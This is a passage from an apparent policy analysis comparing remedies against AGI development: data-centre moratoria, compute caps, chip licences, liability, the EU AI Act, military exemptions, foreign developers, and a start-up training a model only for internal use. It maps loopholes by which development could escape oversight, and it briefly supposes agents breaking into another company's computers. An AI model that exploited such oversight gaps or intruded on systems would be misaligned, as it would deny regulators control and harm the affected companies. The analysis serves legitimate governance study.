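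New York has gone furthest. Its legislature passed a 12-month freeze on permits in June (Dalban, 2026, *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*). On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order that paused new projects of more than 50 megawatts while officials study their effects on the electricity grid, water and air. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that this was the first statewide moratorium and that 13 other legislatures had also considered restrictions. State lawmakers consider the order too weak, and a stricter bill was on its way to Hochul in early December (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*).

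Voters favoured tighter control of data centres in 46 of the 47 local ballot measures decided by 4 November 2026, according to a count cited in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). The issue was already contentious in these places, so the country as a whole may be less hostile to them.

| Place | Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
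| New York State | Pause of up to a year on projects above 50 megawatts | In force since July |
| Maine | 18-month pause on sites above 20 megawatts | Vetoed by the governor in April |
| Virginia | Three-year statewide pause | Proposed by a state senator in October |
| Edmond, Oklahoma | Pause on permits to build or expand | Extended to June 2027 |
| Memphis, Tennessee | Temporary pause | In force while the city prepares permanent rules |

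Nobody has a reliable total for the capacity affected. Data Center Watch reports that large projects needing more than 12 gigawatts were seeking grid connections in New York. At about a kilowatt each, 12 gigawatts would run 12 million H100s, compared with roughly 20 million AI chips in the world today. But the 12 gigawatts include projects that are not data centres, and developers often apply for more connections than they will use, so the amount of AI computing delayed is probably much smaller.

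### How a moratorium differs from a compute cap

A moratorium and a cap both limit compute, but a moratorium does so by limiting buildings, regardless of what anyone trains in them. New York's order would allow a new site just below its 50-megawatt threshold, which could run almost 50,000 H100s. At 40 percent of full speed, these chips would perform about 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a year, slightly more than the estimated training compute of Grok 4. The site would exceed the strictest proposed cap, 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, in about 14 hours. The order would also block a much larger data centre even if it only stored photographs.

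A moratorium also would not affect existing sites. If every country banned new data centres tomorrow, the owner of the largest known AI data centre (1.5 million H100-equivalents) could still perform nearly 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in three months, about five times the highest proposed cap. If AGI would take 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP with today's methods, the owner could train it there in about six and a half months. Owners could also replace old chips with more efficient ones, increasing computing power without new buildings or more electricity.

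A worldwide freeze on data-centre construction would still slow AI development. Without new sites, the largest training runs could not keep growing fivefold a year for long, and companies would have to divide their existing capacity between training new models and serving customers. A local freeze does much less because developers can build elsewhere. Training is especially easy to move, since the data centre does not have to be near the model's users. Many of the largest training sites are in states such as Texas and Tennessee, which New York's order does not affect.

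Industry supporters are more worried that New York's decision would encourage Democrats elsewhere to add restrictions, a fear reported in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026). If enough states did so, developers might have to build abroad, where they would face export controls on chips and higher political risks. But a country that wanted the investment could offer them land and electricity, and the United States would then have less control over what they trained.

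Moratoria on new data centres can also work against antitrust. They make existing data centres more valuable, and most of the largest belong to the companies the critics want to weaken. A start-up would have to rent from those companies at higher prices. Critics who support both remedies would need rules on who gets the existing capacity.

Residents mostly object to electricity bills, water use, noise and pollution, so the popularity of moratoria doesn't necessarily mean that people want to prevent AGI. A company could meet many of these objections by paying for power lines, using less water and building its own clean power supply, and the local government might then let construction resume. A moratorium meant to stop AGI would need a condition about AI itself, such as proof that developers could control the systems they planned to train.

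Even a temporary freeze on data-centre construction could help governments that wanted a compute cap. Inspectors would have fewer new sites to find, and they could use the time to register existing chips and install monitoring equipment.

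## Unreleased models, military projects and foreign developers

A strict rule can still miss a developer that sells nothing, works for a government or trains its models in another country.

### Models used only inside the company

Developers normally use their strongest models internally before selling them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that Anthropic had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it. METR estimated in early 2026 that internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones, a figure cited in Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025, updated in 2026).

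Anthropic's own publications from 2026 describe important work by models that it had not released:

- In August Anthropic reported a new result related to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. An employee who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the hypothesis itself. Its first 650 ideas failed. Asked to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents.
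- In September Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) described how an internal general-purpose model rewrote the code of more than 30 biology models in just under four weeks. They now run about four times as fast on average.
- In October Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. An internal model found the main algorithm without human input, in 14 million tokens of output. The paper adds that an internal OpenAI model independently produced a similar result.

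AI research matters more than mathematics for preventing AGI. METR found that work inside Anthropic was improving the company's models about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The estimate falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models. Even at that rate, a company could use each model to help develop the next and get much closer to AGI without releasing any of them.

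Several remedies would not apply to a company that uses its model only internally. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and California's training-data law applies when a developer offers a system to the public. According to Maheshwari and colleagues, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models do require developers to plan for the risks of internal use and report on them. But reporting does not prevent internal use, and the Californian duty applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

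Whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use is unsettled, but Pistillo argues that it often does. The Act applies when a provider puts an AI system into service in the EU, which includes supplying it for the provider's own use. A company that gives an unreleased research agent to its staff in Paris may therefore be covered. The rules for general-purpose models apply only once a model is "placed on the market", but recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, treats a model as placed on the market when a company builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A model that does research needs tools and access to computers, so it will almost always be part of a system.

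The Act has two exemptions for research. One covers research, testing and development before a system goes on sale or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. The other covers systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads the second narrowly, by analogy with EU chemicals law, which treats small, controlled laboratory experiments more leniently than product development. On this reading, a small model built to study deception would be exempt, but a large one that speeds up work on the company's next product would not.

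A potentially more important exception in Recital 97 is that the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company with no customers could easily argue that its internal use is inessential, but a company that sells AI would struggle to do so if it were using the model to develop its next product.

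### State and military projects

The AI Act does not apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", even if a private contractor develops or operates them. If the contractor also sells the system to hospitals or police forces, the Act covers those uses. Military and civilian AI often come from the same companies. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

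In the United States, strict liability would have little effect on the government. People can sue it for many kinds of negligence, but in 1972 the Supreme Court held that they cannot sue it under strict liability. The case concerned a house damaged by sonic booms from military aircraft. Congress would have to change the law before victims of a dangerous government AI system could sue under strict liability.

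Contractors have a defence of their own. In 1988 the Supreme Court considered the death of a Marine pilot who drowned because he could not open the escape hatch of his crashed helicopter. It held that a manufacturer is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions are met:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment met them.
3. The manufacturer warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

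An AI developer would have difficulty meeting the first condition, because nobody writes specifications for a model's weights. A general model bought off the shelf would probably not qualify. But the government can also agree in advance to pay a contractor's damages for unusually hazardous work. Victims would then receive money, but the developer would have less reason to be careful.

Copyright is also weaker against the government. If a contractor copies books with federal authorisation while working for the government, the copyright owners can claim money from the government but cannot get a court order to stop the copying or destroy the model.

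Compute caps would bind governments only if those governments agreed. Aguirre wants "jurisdictions hosting AI systems" to impose the caps, and his key provisions contain no military exception. But a government that passes a domestic cap can exempt its own military, even by accident. American courts presume that the word "person" in a federal statute does not include the federal government, so a law that barred any person from training a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP might not apply to a military laboratory.

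Aguirre says governments will need agreements "to stop themselves". Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would bind the states that joined it. The plans by Miotti and colleagues and by Al Ramiah and colleagues also depend on governments accepting international limits on their own projects.

An idea in Aguirre could make it harder for a government to exempt itself from a cap. Chips with metered licences could require signatures from several authorities, for example any three of five governments, so that no single government could authorise a large training run on its own chips. This would work only for chips built with the feature, and a determined government might find a way to disable it.

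History gives reasons to doubt that states would comply with such limits. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. That treaty had no inspections, though most of the compute proposals would include them. Aguirre himself observes that major powers have rarely been prevented from developing a technology they strongly wanted. He is more hopeful about technologies they choose not to develop, such as armies of cloned soldiers. AGI is a harder case because, he says, governments privately see it as a possible military revolution comparable to nuclear weapons.

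### How far behind foreign and open models are

If one country stops its developers, the effect on the world depends on how soon others could catch up. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. It also finds that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026. The gap is larger when measured by Epoch AI's index of ability, where the average difference was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year.

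The gap looks smaller in Stanford's AI Index, which put the top American and Chinese models 2.7 percent apart, according to Caixin Global (2026). But a percentage difference in scores does not show how long the weaker developer would take to catch up. The comparisons also mostly leave out unreleased models. If American companies' internal models are two months ahead of their public ones, the best open-weight model was about six months behind the best American model in the spring. The gap may have grown since then if AI is speeding up research at the leading companies.

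Suppose American developers would reach AGI in two years, and the United States alone stops them today. If Chinese developers are seven months behind and keep the same pace, the ban delays AGI by only seven months. If they progress half as fast because they no longer have new American models to learn from, they need 62 months instead of 31, and the delay is a little over three years. The effect of a national ban therefore depends heavily on how much foreign developers rely on American models. They probably rely on them to some extent, since OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used output from OpenAI's models for training.

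Foreign developers also need much less compute than the leaders did. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, about the same as Grok 4 from the previous July. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, about one-ninetieth of its estimate for Grok 4, which it calls speculative. A cap of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would not have affected Kimi K2.5 even if every country had adopted it, but the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would have prohibited the model.

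### What one country can do about developers abroad

A large market gives a government some influence over foreign companies. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a system on the European market, wherever the company is based. Pistillo points out that the Act can also apply to a system run elsewhere if people use its output in the EU. Companies often prefer to make one product for all markets, so a European rule can change what they sell elsewhere.

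But a company can also stay out of the EU market. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models in the EU because of the regulatory environment there, though it continued to develop them. This supports one of Aguirre's main criticisms of the AI Act, that it does not treat AGI as an unacceptable risk or prevent anyone from developing it, and at most limits its deployment in Europe. That criticism is correct, since nothing in the Act forbids a company to build AGI in California and use it there. Aguirre also considers enforcement against American companies weak. This may prove too pessimistic for companies that want European customers, because the EU can fine them.

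Fines and damages are hard to collect from a company with no local assets. Between 2022 and 2024, regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined the American facial-recognition company Clearview AI about €90 million in total for collecting Europeans' photos. Clearview disputed their authority and kept operating in the United States. Strict data-purpose rules would face the same difficulty, and so would liability judgments, especially against Chinese companies, because the United States and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's court judgments.

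A victim might have more success suing a local company than a foreign developer. The strict liability Aguirre proposes would apply to companies that host a dangerous model as well as those that create it. An American cloud company could therefore owe damages for harm done by a Chinese model on its servers. That might discourage American companies from offering the model, but it would not stop a Chinese developer from training a better one.

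American chip export rules can directly affect training abroad by making the largest runs harder, but smaller runs remain possible. About 2,000 H100s running at 40 percent of full speed could train a model like Kimi K2.5 in 12 weeks. At the same speed, 750 H100s, roughly the threshold in the new US rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies, could do it in about seven months. China also makes its own AI chips, so stricter controls would not reduce its supply to zero.

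Of these methods, only a treaty could stop development in both the United States and China. Aguirre argues that the ban on superintelligence has to be international because developers can avoid a local one by moving. The two countries would each have to decide against building superintelligence, then enforce agreed limits at home and verify that the other was doing the same. He does not think this requires a world regulator.

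### The remedies compared

The table shows how each remedy would work if a government adopted it. Existing laws are narrower in several cases.

| Remedy | Stage | Model used only internally | State or military project | Developer abroad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute cap | Training; also use in some plans | Applies | Applies if the government binds itself | Needs a treaty or a similar foreign law |
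| Chip registration and metered licences | Before and during training | Apply | Apply if the government accepts them | Apply to exported chips with these features |
| Approval before training | Before training | Applies | Depends on the law | Needs a similar foreign law |
| Approval before release | Release | Does not apply | Usually does not apply | Applies to sales in the country |
| Outside audits | Usually after training | Apply if the law covers internal use | Secrecy limits access | Apply to companies that want local customers |
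| Strict liability | After harm | Applies if outsiders are harmed | US government immune; contractors may have a defence | Damages are hard to collect |
| EU intended-purpose duties | Sale or first use | Disputed | Exempt if purely military | Apply if the system or its output is used in the EU |
| Strict purpose limits on data | Data collection and training | Apply, but breaches are hard to detect | Current EU data law exempts national security | Hard to enforce |
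| Publishing training-data records | Release | Usually does not apply | Usually does not apply | Applies to products offered locally |
| Permission for training data | Data collection | Applies, but breaches are hard to detect | US owners can claim only money | Depends on foreign copyright law |
| Antitrust | Any stage, often after years in court | Little effect without a product | US government exempt | Applies to business in the country |
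| Data-centre moratorium | Construction | Applies only to new sites | States have less power over federal sites | Does not apply |

### A company that sells nothing

A Californian start-up could train a general model, use it only to improve its own AI research and sell nothing. Investors have already funded a similar plan at Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024. The company said at the start that it would release no product before superintelligence, and by April 2025 investors reportedly valued it at $32 billion.

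The imaginary company collects text from the web and rents 100,000 H100s. After about five months of training, it has used 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

A company that offers nothing to the public would not have to publish a description of its training data. A law requiring permission to use the data would make the training unlawful, as would a strict purpose rule. But the owners of the text could not query the model to check whether it was trained on their work, so they might never know unless an employee told them. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would exempt research projects from some duties, and the company would probably claim that exemption.

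A moratorium on new data centres would not stop the project, because the company rents chips in an existing one. It might have to pay more for them. Separating cloud companies from AI developers would not affect the project if ordinary investors funded it. A company without products has no market share that a competition authority could call a monopoly.

Chip registration would show the government where the 100,000 chips were, and metered licences would let it stop them. The company would reach the compute cap proposed by Scher and colleagues in about seven hours, but would finish training at half of Aguirre's cap. Aguirre's plan would still require it to report the run to regulators. If regulators expected the model to be highly autonomous, general and capable, the company would also need approval for a safety and security plan before training.

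Aguirre's cap might stop the next model. If the first model wrote training data for a successor of the same size, their combined compute would reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. If the first model only suggested better algorithms, it is unclear whether its compute would count towards the successor's total. If it does not, the company could use AI to make its training more efficient and stay below the cap.

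Once the model was in use, the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would not apply because the company never released the model. California's rules on assessing internal use would not apply either, because the company has too little revenue. Outside auditors would need legal powers to stop the project. The SAFE AI Act's plan to put government evaluators inside AI companies might cover the project, depending on which companies the final law included.

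The EU's AI Act would not apply if the company kept its staff, model and results outside Europe. If it had researchers in Paris, it could rely on recital 97's exception for internal processes. The high-risk rules would not stop it either. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, providers should describe a system's intended use unambiguously, and "improving our own AI research" is unambiguous and is not on the list of high-risk uses.

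Under Aguirre's strict liability rule, the company could not use the exemption for small models, because its training run exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If its agents broke into another company's computers, it would have to pay for the harm, up to the company's full value. If the agents harmed nobody outside the company, it would owe nothing. A judge could order the company to stop before any harm occurred if the statute allowed, but someone would first have to find out about the project and bring a case.
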